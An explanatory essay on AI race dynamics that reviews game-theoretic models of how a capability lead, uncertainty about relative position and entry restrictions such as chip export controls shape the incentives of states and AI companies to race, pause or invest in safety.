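# How a lead in AI development, and uncertainty about who leads, affect the incentive to shut rivals out

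## What it means to lead and to restrict entry

A few companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A company or country that is ahead can use its lead to slow down and to test and repair its systems while no rival is close enough to overtake it. It can also try to keep its lead, either by continuing to advance or by denying rivals what they need to catch up.

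In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, urged the United States to compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would let it "cash in" some of its margin for extra safety work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this plan assumes a government that would want to use its lead that way. In September 2026, during a dispute over whether to slow AI development, President Donald Trump instead cited the American lead over China as a reason not to combine the two countries' AI efforts. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

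### Leaders, laggards and the gap

The leader is the state or company whose AI capability is ahead, and the laggard is the one behind it. The distinction between states and companies matters because OpenAI can pull ahead of its American competitor Anthropic, or fall behind it, without changing where the United States stands against China. To shut rivals out, a government can forbid exports, while a company can only withhold its own products or outbid its competitors for chips and staff.

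The gap, or lead, is the difference in capability between the leader and the laggard. It is easy to confuse with how far the leader has got ahead of safety, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) measures the two separately in a model of two AI companies. The second measure is the distance between the more capable company and a safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for. This threshold rises at a steady rate.

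A leader has to watch both its lead over the laggard and how far its capability exceeds the safety threshold. In a made-up example, the leader's capability is 10, the laggard's is 7 and the safety threshold is 8. The laggard advances by one point a month and the threshold rises by half a point. If the leader stops, the threshold takes four months to reach 10, but the laggard gets there in three. The leader's 3-point lead is therefore too small to cover the whole pause, while a 4-point lead would be just enough. The same lead may be ample for one leader and too small for another that is further above the safety threshold.

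People usually measure the gap in months, but it can also be measured in compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models). Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American edge over China is having about nine times as much compute, rather than a few months of research. The unit affects the decision whether to pause, because a six-month pause can use up a six-month lead but doesn't take away a country's chips.

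An actor's relative position is where it stands compared with its rivals. An actor may know its position, misjudge it or be unsure of it, and it acts on what it believes.

### What caution costs

A leader in AI development usually has to choose between making a system safer and getting it sooner or more capable. This is called the safety-performance trade-off. In the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), each state has a research capability *x* and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. If it wins, its technology works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every state. A state with a capability of 1.5 that picks a safety level of 0.8 has a performance of 0.7 and, if it wins, a 20% risk of disaster. If it cuts safety to 0.3, its performance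 rises to 1.2 and the risk rises to 70%.

How much risk a state will take depends partly on how bad it considers a rival's win. Emery-Xu and colleagues set the value of winning safely at 1 and the value of a disaster at 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. A state hardly minds who wins when η is close to 0, but considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when η is 1.

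According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), caution for a company means curating data, testing systems, studying their social effects, delaying a release, and sometimes abandoning a lucrative product. Delay hurts a company most when there is an advantage to being first, since the first company can lock in customers and acquire scarce hardware, data and research talent before its competitors do. Askell and colleagues concede that this advantage may be weak or absent in AI, because a latecomer can free-ride on the front-runner's research and enter a market that is better understood.

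The size of the trade-off between safety and staying ahead is disputed. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety concerns affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they help or hurt America's position. If that is right, a leader needs only a small lead to be cautious without falling behind, and a close race is a weak reason to skip precautions.

Even cheap safety work takes time, though. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that this holds even if AI systems do most of the work of aligning their successors, which means getting them to behave as their developers intend. This is the reason for pacing, which means slowing or pausing capability development so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have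 to slow down.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

An actor may not know its own capability. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues call unknown information, a state cannot tell whether its money and laboratories contribute to progress at all. They treat this case as a lower bound, since real developers generally have some idea of how to build their systems.

Information is public when every actor knows everyone's capability and can therefore be certain of its relative position. More often, an actor knows its own capability but has to guess its rival's, which makes the information private. AI companies' internal models can be ahead of the ones they have released, so, as Fudenberg and Koh stress, a competitor may be judging them by out-of-date models. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments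 may look at the same evidence and disagree about who is stronger.

Even so, it may be unsure whether being ahead decides anything. Part of this doubt is about luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues give state *i* a probability of winning against state *j* of

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}$$

where *k* is each state's performance and *m* is decisiveness, or how surely a small advantage in performance wins the race. Take a state that is ahead by 0.5. With *m* at 1 it wins about 62 per cent of the time, and with *m* at 10 more than 99 per cent. Low decisiveness fits a technology that nobody yet knows how to build, where a weaker team may stumble on the answer first. High decisiveness fits the next version of something familiar.

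The remaining doubt is about what a lead is worth, which a leader may not know even if it knows exactly how far ahead it is. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins," which implies that the race has an end and that the winner gets nearly everything. Askell and colleagues think AI may instead be a perpetual race, in which companies keep working to stay ahead and none ever finally wins. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously, but they also report the views of sceptics. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a vastly superhuman AI would struggle to overcome, and others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A critique on Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, rejects the idea of a race that a country must win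 at all costs.

### What a restriction withholds, and from whom

An entry restriction is any measure that prevents others from developing advanced AI or makes it more expensive for them, whatever its stated purpose. The definition excludes motive because one measure can serve both safety and advantage, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each mattered to those who designed it.

Compute is the most familiar thing to withhold. In October 2022 and October 2023, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield, who describes these rules as the start of "a de facto non-proliferation regime".

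A government can also withhold finished models. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Data is harder to restrict, partly because a strong model's answers can be used to train other models, a practice known as distillation. A leader that stops rivals from collecting its model's answers in bulk therefore denies them training data as well as a service.

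Restrictions on people include limits on who may work for whom and on who may buy a company along with its engineers. China, the laggard in AI, also imposes such limits. In spring 2026, its National Development and Reform Commission blocked the American company Meta from acquiring Manus, an AI firm of Chinese origin (Zhang, 2026).

Withholding permission to operate is the broadest way a government can restrict entry, because even a developer with plenty of chips, data and staff needs that permission. Amodei has proposed rules, modelled on those for aviation, that would require the most advanced models to undergo technical testing.

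Restrictions can also be classified by whom they shut out. The chip controls target a foreign rival. A testing regime formally applies to every developer in the country, but a domestic newcomer may find it harder to satisfy than an established company would. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warning that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. A worldwide moratorium on frontier development, which some campaigners want, would stop every developer, including the leader, from going beyond a certain limit.

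A measure can affect people other than those it names. The June 2026 directive covered foreigners, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate them from its other users, so it disabled the two models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

### Imposed limits and shared limits

One side can impose a limit on another, as Washington did with chips, or both sides can accept one. A measure such as a cap on computing power is an entry restriction when a leader enforces it only on a laggard, but it is closer to arms control when it binds both.

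Leaders that slow down have a reason to want their rivals to slow down too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported fears among American laboratories and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead. For much the same reason, Fortune (2026) reported, AI companies want government-backed rules that set the same limits for all of them at the same time, with a way to verify that a slowdown is happening.

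A shared limit can treat the parties differently. *The IAEA Solution*, whose title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

A shared limit can still exclude states that decline to join. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements. Three include export controls on AI chips, two include caps on chip production, and one would restrict access to cloud computing for countries outside the agreement. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) uses access to advanced chips as both reward and penalty, so that states would join a non-proliferation regime to keep buying them. States that stayed out of this shared limit would face an embargo.

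### Six competing expectations

People who argue about leads and restrictions rely on a few expectations, many of which conflict. Each of the six below has a plausible reason behind it.

- A bigger lead makes its holder safer. Delay costs less when nobody is close behind, and Askell and colleagues accordingly expect a front-runner's incentive to trade safety for speed to shrink as the gap grows.

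- A bigger lead makes its holder less willing to bargain. An agreement asks the leader to give up or share an advantage that the laggard does not have, so the leader has more to lose by signing and less to fear from having no deal.

- Exclusion buys time. A laggard that cannot get chips or models closes the gap more slowly, which leaves the leader more room to pause. This is why Parrack has to consider, as an objection to pacing, what would happen if the United States slowed down and its export controls failed.

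- Exclusion provokes the excluded. Belfield expects a non-proliferation regime to encourage smuggling, methods that need less compute and home-grown chip industries, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds the use of lower-grade chips in larger quantities. There is a political side as well. President Xi Jinping has objected to what he calls the "overstretching" of national security, as Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, reported, and US senators warned, according to Fortune (2026), that sudden limits on American models would give China an opening with foreign customers.

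- Not knowing who leads helps agreement. A government that may turn out to be behind has reason to want limits that would protect it in that case, and its rival can reason the same way. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related danger in knowing too much, though it concerns safety rather than treaties: rivals who discover that they are neck and neck may cut corners to get in front.

- Not knowing who leads prevents agreement. Neither side can tell what it would be giving up, and each may suspect the other of hiding a lead or of building one in secret after signing. Both may also believe that they are ahead, in which case each will expect the other to make the concessions.

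## Models in which rivals choose safety once

A small family of mathematical models formalizes two of these expectations, that a bigger lead makes the leader act more safely and that not knowing who leads can do some good. In these models, rivals start with a given capability and choose once how careful to be, and then one of them wins. They cannot react to each other's choices or shut each other out. The models represent a long race poorly, but they isolate how the capability gap and knowledge of it affect safety.

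### A race that the best performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the original model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. They trade capability for safety in the way described earlier, and only the winner's safety affects the risk of disaster. But luck plays no role, and the team with the highest score (capability minus safety) always wins.

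Safety reduces capability one for one, so going from no precautions to full precautions lowers capability by one unit. A leader that is 0.3 units ahead can take 30% of full precautions before a rival that takes none draws level.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. If μ is 0.5, a reckless team can overtake even the most capable careful one. If μ is 5, cutting corners helps a team by at most the equivalent of one unit of capability, so capability usually decides the race. Armstrong and colleagues find that a higher μ lowers the risk of disaster whatever the teams know about each other.

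The model's prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own. The paper suggests that real teams might get there gradually, each trimming its safety a little in response to the others. The formulas cover any number of teams, but two are enough to show the effect of information.

### Adding luck

In this original model, a lead of one thousandth of a unit settles the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider that unrealistic, because research involves luck. They keep the rest of the model for two states and make winning a matter of probability. The expected payoff of state *i* against state *j* is

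$$u_i = s_i \Pr(i \text{ wins}) + (1-\eta)\, s_j \Pr(j \text{ wins})$$

and the chance of winning follows the logistic formula given earlier, with performance *k* = *x* − *s*. As before, *x* is a state's capability, *s* its safety, η the enmity between the states and *m* the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, while at *m* = 6 a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. As *m* goes to infinity, luck disappears and the model becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues built.

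The effect of decisiveness is easiest to see for two states that are exactly equal and know it. Each has reason to cut corners only to the extent that doing so improves its chance of winning. Their equilibrium safety is 2/(*m*η), capped at 1. With η at 0.9, both take full precautions if *m* is below about 2.2. Their safety falls to 0.37 at *m* = 6 and 0.11 at *m* = 20, and approaches zero as luck disappears.

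### When nobody knows its own capability

Under unknown information, neither state knows even its own capability, so both choose the same level of safety:

$$s = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\mu}{2\eta\,[F(\mu)-F(0)]}\right\}$$

*F* is the probability distribution of a state's capability once luck is added to it. The term in square brackets approaches 1 as luck disappears, which leaves μ/(2η). With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the values Emery-Xu and colleagues use in their main plot, each state chooses a safety of 0.8 in a race without luck, and the risk of disaster is 20%. At *m* = 6 the risk is about 5%.

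States are cautious here because each has an even chance of being behind. Cutting safety might save a state from losing, but it might equally endanger a win that the state would have had anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research at the time was close to this condition, because organisations knew what money and talent they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

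### When each state knows only its own

With private information, a state can adjust its safety to its own capability. The equilibrium is

$$s(x) = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\int_{-\infty}^{x}F(c)^{\eta}\,dc}{F(x)^{\eta}}\right\}$$

which simplifies to *x*/(1 + η) when there is no luck, again up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore rises with a state's own capability. If η is 0.9, a state with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety of 0.21 and one with a capability of 1.2 chooses 0.63. The weaker state seldom wins, so it seldom has to live with the danger it creates, and it badly needs the extra performance. The stronger state has a probable victory to protect.

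The caution of strong states never makes up for the recklessness of weak ones. In a race without luck, even the most capable state possible chooses a safety level of μ/(1 + η). Because η is at most 1, this can't exceed the μ/(2η) that every state chooses under unknown information. In the plotted case, the two levels are 0.76 and 0.8.

This is because weak states, by cutting safety, move closer to the strong ones in performance. Capabilities between 0 and 1.44 turn into performances between 0 and 0.68. A small cut in safety then lets a state overtake more rivals, which tempts strong states to cut safety too. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that unknown information is no riskier than private information at any level of decisiveness. In this model, then, states would be better off not learning how capable they are.

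### When everyone can see the gap

With public information, states respond to the gap between them, Δ, rather than to their own capability. There is a simple solution when decisiveness is very high:

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right), \qquad s_{\text{laggard}} = (1-\eta)\min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right)$$

This follows from what the laggard could gain by overtaking. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard has to choose *s* − Δ to catch up, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − η)*s*. The leader raises *s* until these payoffs are equal, at *s* = Δ/η, because the laggard would try to overtake if the leader were any more careful.

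Suppose the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.9. The leader chooses a safety of one third and the laggard one thirtieth. Overtaking would give the laggard a one-in-thirty chance of a safe win, worth 0.033. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.033 to the laggard, because the leader has a one-in-three chance of a safe win and the laggard values that a tenth as much as its own. The laggard therefore gains nothing by overtaking, and the leader wins with a two-thirds risk of disaster. If the gap is 0.9, the leader can choose full safety and still win, so the risk is zero.

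Enmity therefore determines how big a lead is needed for full safety. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader with the same gap of 0.3 chooses a safety of 0.6, and a gap of 0.5 is enough for full safety. When a rival's victory is nearly as bad as a disaster, the leader needs to be almost one unit ahead. In the plotted case, two randomly chosen states are at least 0.9 apart only about 14% of the time.

### Whether revealing the gap helps

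Revealing capabilities can raise or lower safety. Suppose a leader has a capability of 1.2, enmity is 0.9 and luck plays no part. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety of 0.63. It takes full precautions if it learns that its rival's capability is 0.2, but cuts its safety to 0.11 if it learns that its rival's capability is 1.1.

Which effect is stronger depends partly on how widely capabilities vary. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for two rivals with an enmity of 0.9 in a race without luck:

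| Maximum capability (μ) | Unknown information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 82% | 81% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 5% | 17% |

Under private information, the danger comes from a weak state winning, which happens only if its rival is also weak. Two weak rivals become very unlikely as capabilities spread out. Under public information, two strong states can also endanger everyone if their capabilities are close, and this happens more often.

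Whether public or private information is safer depends on how much luck affects the outcome. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is safer when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and riskier when it is above that. As *m* falls, states that know they are closely matched gain less by cutting corners and quickly become more careful. Halving *m* doubles the safety of two equal states until they reach full precautions. States with private information respond more slowly because a weak state cannot tell whether its rival is far ahead or just as weak, so it keeps taking risks.

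High decisiveness is not enough on its own to make public information worse. Without any luck, the plotted case is almost exactly a tie, so the disadvantage that appears above *m* = 6 disappears again in the limit. The published article also gives a condition for public information to be riskier in that limit, but it seems to contain a misprint. It reads

$$\mu > \frac{(\eta+1)^3+\eta^2}{3\eta}$$

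which would require μ to exceed 2.8 when η is 0.9. That is hard to reconcile with a plot drawn for μ = 1.44. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues lead to a square in place of the cube, and the corrected condition applies only when μ is at least 1 + η.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure is useful early on, while progress is uncertain, and becomes dangerous in the final stages of a race or in a well-understood field. They admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, so nobody can say which case describes AI development. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested in safety, contrary to the original model's prediction. This fits a race in which luck matters a good deal, but the laboratories may also have invested because customers, regulators and employees wanted safety. The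 three researchers warn against relying heavily on any one model, including their own.

### Changing what is at stake

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by companies to donate part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. This lowers effective enmity because it reduces both the value of winning and the harm of losing. Suppose enmity is 0.9, the companies pledge half the prize, and they consider having the prize donated only 20% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls to 0.5, and a leader with a gap of 0.3 raises its safety from one third to 0.6 without getting further ahead.

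Other changes make the race more dangerous. A losing state may also run hazardous tests, though both original models assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety depend partly on the loser. Each state then bears the whole burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival, so it takes less care. In the case they plot, with unknown information and no luck, the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 56% if the winner's and loser's safety count equally. Carelessness can also spread, because if one state minds a disaster less than the other, the more cautious state responds by lowering its own safety.

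The original models also cap the harm from a disaster at that of a safe win by a rival at maximum enmity. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) remove this cap in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They model two states that either pause, which is fully safe, or race towards superintelligence, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win, and *C* can be greater than 1. Their measure of luck, which they call technological uncertainty (σ), is the reciprocal of decisiveness (*m*), so σ = 0.1 corresponds to *m* = 10.

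At that level, with a winner-takes-all prize, their formulas imply that racing is the only stable outcome for two equal states if *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9, both pause. Doubling σ lowers the 1.6 threshold to about 0.8, because racing is less tempting when it is less likely to succeed.

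A larger gap between the two states can make the leader readier to pause and the laggard harder to persuade. If the leader is 0.3 ahead, it prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard joins it only if *C* is at least 3.9, more than double the figure for equal states. This result depends on giving states only two options. A leader that could slow down slightly might hold off the laggard without pausing. Roussel and colleagues also leave out uncertainty about the size of the gap. They expect it would make a joint pause easier but have not tested this.

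### When the leader misjudges its lead

The states in these models may lack information, but they hold no false beliefs. They know how widely capabilities vary, how decisive the race is and how much enmity there is, and under public information they also know the exact gap between them. Real leaders can be wrong about all of these.

Suppose the gap is 0.9 but the leader believes it is 0.3. With enmity at 0.9 and no luck involved, the leader chooses a safety level of one third, although it would still have won with full precautions. The mistake creates a two-thirds risk of disaster without improving the leader's chance of winning.

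Suppose the gap is 0.3 but the leader believes it is 0.9. The leader takes full precautions, which lets the laggard overtake it. A laggard that notices this can win with a safety of just under 0.7, which leaves about a 30% risk of disaster, compared with two-thirds if the leader had known the true gap. A laggard that doesn't notice keeps its safety at one thirtieth, wins, and almost certainly causes a disaster.

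With these numbers, the false alarm hurts the leader more than false confidence does. The false alarm lowers the leader's expected payoff from 1 to one third, while false confidence lowers it from one third to at most 0.07. Assuming that a rival is close, as people often do to be safe, can therefore be the worse mistake. Other values could reverse this, and a government may mind losing a race more than the model assumes.

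Such mistakes are plausible in AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how a single national AI project could protect itself, cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in the past. It warns that misjudging how close a race is could push a project's leaders into taking risks. It recommends better intelligence, for example from tracking chip smuggling and data centres' electricity use. Better intelligence would correct a false alarm, but if the rival really is close, it would confirm the fear that makes a leader neglect safety.

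A state can also be wrong about decisiveness. Two equal states with an enmity of 0.9 would choose a safety of 0.74 if *m* were 3, but only 0.22 if both believed it was 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can raise risk. They add that a state may cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive.

Losing also looks worse to a state that thinks its rival is careless, because the state gets (1 − η)*s* from the rival's victory, where *s* is the rival's safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this a "Saviour's Trap", in which an actor that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has a stronger urge to go first. If both sides think this, both will hurry. Preliminary analysis in the paper suggests that the trap can arise without any misjudgement, because rivals that invest different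 amounts in safety research would actually pose different risks.

### Fixed capability and no way to exclude

Emery-Xu and colleagues justify holding capabilities fixed by arguing that technology races are usually too short for states to increase their military budgets much. This is less convincing for AI, where a race can last long enough for companies and governments to buy more chips and build data centres. With fixed capabilities, a leader also cannot use up its lead gradually, pausing for a while and speeding up if a rival approaches. Each of the three information conditions also stays the same throughout the race. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that rivals see a company's internal capabilities only after a delay, a case between private and public information.

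These models also assume that every rival takes part in the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a state facing the true cost of a race might prefer to stay out, as most states have done with nuclear weapons. The models don't let one state keep another out, so they don't directly show when a leader would want to do so.

The models' payoffs suggest when a leader would gain from shutting a rival out. With public information and no luck, the leader's expected payoff is the gap divided by the enmity, Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, widening the gap from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the payoff from one third to two thirds, but widening it beyond 0.9 would add nothing. A leader would therefore gain most from an entry restriction while its rival was close, and nothing once its lead was large enough to win with full safety precautions. A leader that underestimated its lead might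 restrict its rival needlessly. If luck mattered, some incentive would remain even with a large lead, because the laggard could still win.

The laggard's payoff also rises with the gap, because a leader that is further ahead is more careful, which benefits the laggard too. This does not imply that laggards should welcome restrictions, because the models assume that a laggard cannot retaliate or find other suppliers, and that its enmity stays the same however the leader treats it. Exclusion could defeat its own purpose if it made the two sides more hostile. For example, if a restriction widened the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

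## Models in which rivals watch each other over time

Real developers can change course during a race. A leader can slow down and see whether its rival does the same, and a laggard can give up, try to catch up or gamble. Several models let rivals respond to each other in these ways, but their results differ on whether a large lead makes the leader careful.

### Patent races

Economists studied such races in the 1980s, with firms competing for a patent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes a race that is profitable for one firm but not for two. Each firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience. If the laggard can never overtake the leader in experience, the leader will be first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. Since the laggard would have to quit then, it quits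 at the start to save money, however small the leader's head start.

A tiny head start no longer ends the race if the laggard can jump ahead, either by making an intermediate discovery first or by working unseen for a while. Firms that are nearly level compete hard, and a firm drops out only if it falls far behind. Secrecy helps keep the race going. As the delay before firms see each other's work shrinks to zero, a tiny head start is again enough to end it.

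Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader tries harder than the laggard and that both try harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a two-stage race. These models cover effort but not safety, which matters for dangerous technologies because a laggard that refuses to quit may harm everyone, rather than just waste money as it would in a patent race.

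### The laggard that gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), adds the risk of a disaster that would harm both rivals. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology and can see the other's level. In every period, a state either waits or deploys a version that its knowledge allows, and then has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

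A version of the technology is most dangerous when the state deploying it barely understands it. A state at level 2 can deploy a powerful version that it barely understands or a weaker one that it understands better. A state at level 1 can deploy only the weaker version, which it barely understands. At level 3 the technology is safe and certain to work. Waiting therefore brings a state closer to safe technology, but its rival may win in the meantime.

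Under the risks that Stafford and colleagues use in one of their plots, if each attempt with the weaker version ends the race 14% of the time, a laggard at level 1 has an 11% chance of disaster and a 3% chance of winning per attempt. If it first catches up to level 2, the same version gives it a 1% chance of disaster and a 13% chance of winning. A laggard that considers its rival's victory almost as bad as a disaster will gamble even at level 1, because the leader will probably win otherwise. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

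A laggard waits if it is less hostile or if its technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning. The risk can then rise when it catches up, because two states that are level may both be tempted to deploy. A level state that waits for the safe technology has an even chance of losing. If it tries the weaker version instead, it has a 14% chance of ending the race at once, which is worth 0.14 × *e*/2, where *e* is enmity (the η of the earlier models). The attempt adds a 1% risk of disaster. If enmity is below about 0.14, the attempt isn't worth that risk and both states can wait until the technology is safe.

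Stafford and colleagues compare the rivals to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are nearly level are unlikely to cut corners if they might get caught, since they could win honestly. Those far behind accept defeat, while those somewhat closer still have a chance, but only if they cheat.

The leader may also accept more risk when the laggard is gambling than when it is waiting, because if the leader deploys early and wins, the race ends before the laggard can cause a disaster.

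Small safety improvements can increase the overall risk of disaster in this model. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the most powerful version a state can build has a 21% risk of disaster. Neither state deploys while one is ahead, and if the other catches up, both use only the better-understood version. If safety research cuts the 21% risk to 16%, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage. Applying the model's rules gives an overall risk of about 4% before the improvement and about 17% after it. A leader that uses its lead to develop a partial fix, and shares it with its rival, could therefore leave both worse off. Larger improvements eventually lower the risk again.

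These figures are for the safest equilibrium, so real rivals might do worse. The model also fixes the speed of research, so neither state can speed up or slow down. Stafford and colleagues accept that outsiders might make a particular race safer by helping the laggard catch up or the leader get further ahead, but they caution against a general rule. They would rather reduce enmity, which never increases the risk in their model.

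### Letting the laggard catch up

Fudenberg and Koh model two companies in a race with no finish line. Each can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change speed at any time. The safety threshold described earlier rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

A disaster can strike only while the more capable company is above the threshold. It can happen at any moment, and it permanently ends both companies' profits. The rate at which disasters strike, called the hazard, may grow with the distance above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because an existing system stays dangerous until safety catches up with it. The trailing company's capability adds no danger.

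A company's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a smaller rate β when its rival's does. If both race, each company's profit therefore grows at α − β.

One possible strategy is to race at full speed forever. The other is pacing, which gives the two companies different roles:

1. The laggard races until it catches up.
2. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, which may be where it already stands, and pauses there until either the threshold or the laggard catches up.
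3. Once the companies are level with each other and with the threshold, both advance at speed *g*, and there is no further risk.

The simplest case has a constant hazard, λ₀, everywhere above the threshold. Suppose the companies are level with each other and with the threshold, and discount future profits at a rate *r*. If both race forever, their profits grow at α − β but are exposed to the hazard. If both pace, their profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β), but are safe. For each unit of current profit, the two futures are worth

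$$\text{racing}=\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda_0}, \qquad \text{pacing}=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

$$\lambda_0 \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each company gives up when both slow down. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, the hazard must reach 0.05 per unit of time. If time is measured in years, that is roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year.

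This condition compares two joint outcomes, so it is not by itself the boundary between racing and pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing becomes an equilibrium at this point, but racing remains one until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α. When both companies slow down, each loses some growth from its own progress but is harmed less by its rival's. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses the growth without that reduction in harm, so the hazard must be greater for slowing down to be worthwhile.

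If α is 0.15 and β is 0.05, the three regions are:

| Hazard per year | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Only racing |
| 0.05 to 0.075 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.075 | Only pacing |

The table covers these two strategies when each company responds only to current capabilities and safety. If the hazard grows with distance, the same cut-offs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the growing hazard.

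In the middle region, both companies are better off pacing but may race because each expects the other to. Even a small loss from slowing down alone can keep a company racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader keeps racing because it would earn 1.5% less if it slowed down until a rival that never slows down caught up, and then raced again. The middle region widens as β grows, so expectations matter more when a rival's progress does more damage.

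Pacing also depends on where the companies start. If they are far above the safety threshold, they would have to forgo growth and live with the danger for a long time before safety caught up, so they keep racing. A company that waits too long to slow down may lose its reason to do so. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 20% a year and a hazard of 0.06, the formulas imply that two evenly matched companies would pause for at most about seven months, compared with up to 2.3 years at a hazard of 0.10.

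A large lead has a similar effect in the middle region. If a leader is exactly at the safety threshold, with a hazard of 0.06 and the other numbers unchanged, the formulas imply that it will slow down and let the laggard catch up when its lead is smaller than about 20 months of full-speed work, and race on when its lead is larger. Slowing down hurts the leader immediately, but the laggard starts to hold back only after it has caught up, which takes longer when the gap is bigger. The one-off models predict that a larger lead has the opposite effect. Above a hazard of 0.075, the leader slows down whatever the size of its lead.

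### When companies hide their latest models

So far, each company can see exactly how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which a company's new models stay hidden until it releases them, after a fixed lag, and only released models earn profits or create risk.

Cheating is more tempting when companies can hide their progress. Suppose both companies have agreed to develop AI at half speed and release their models six months after building them. If one secretly goes to full speed, it will have a lead equal to three months of full-speed work by the time its rival sees the first sign. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't close the gap, so the cheat keeps the extra profit until disaster strikes.

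In the middle region, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers used above, the limit is 3.3 years at a hazard of 0.06, but only about three months at 0.051, where pacing is barely worthwhile. The limit also falls if each company gains more from its own progress and loses equally more from its rival's. Raising α to 0.30 and β to 0.20, which leaves α − β unchanged, cuts the limit at a hazard of 0.06 from 3.3 years to about eight months. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when profits depend heavily on who is ahead and the danger is modest.

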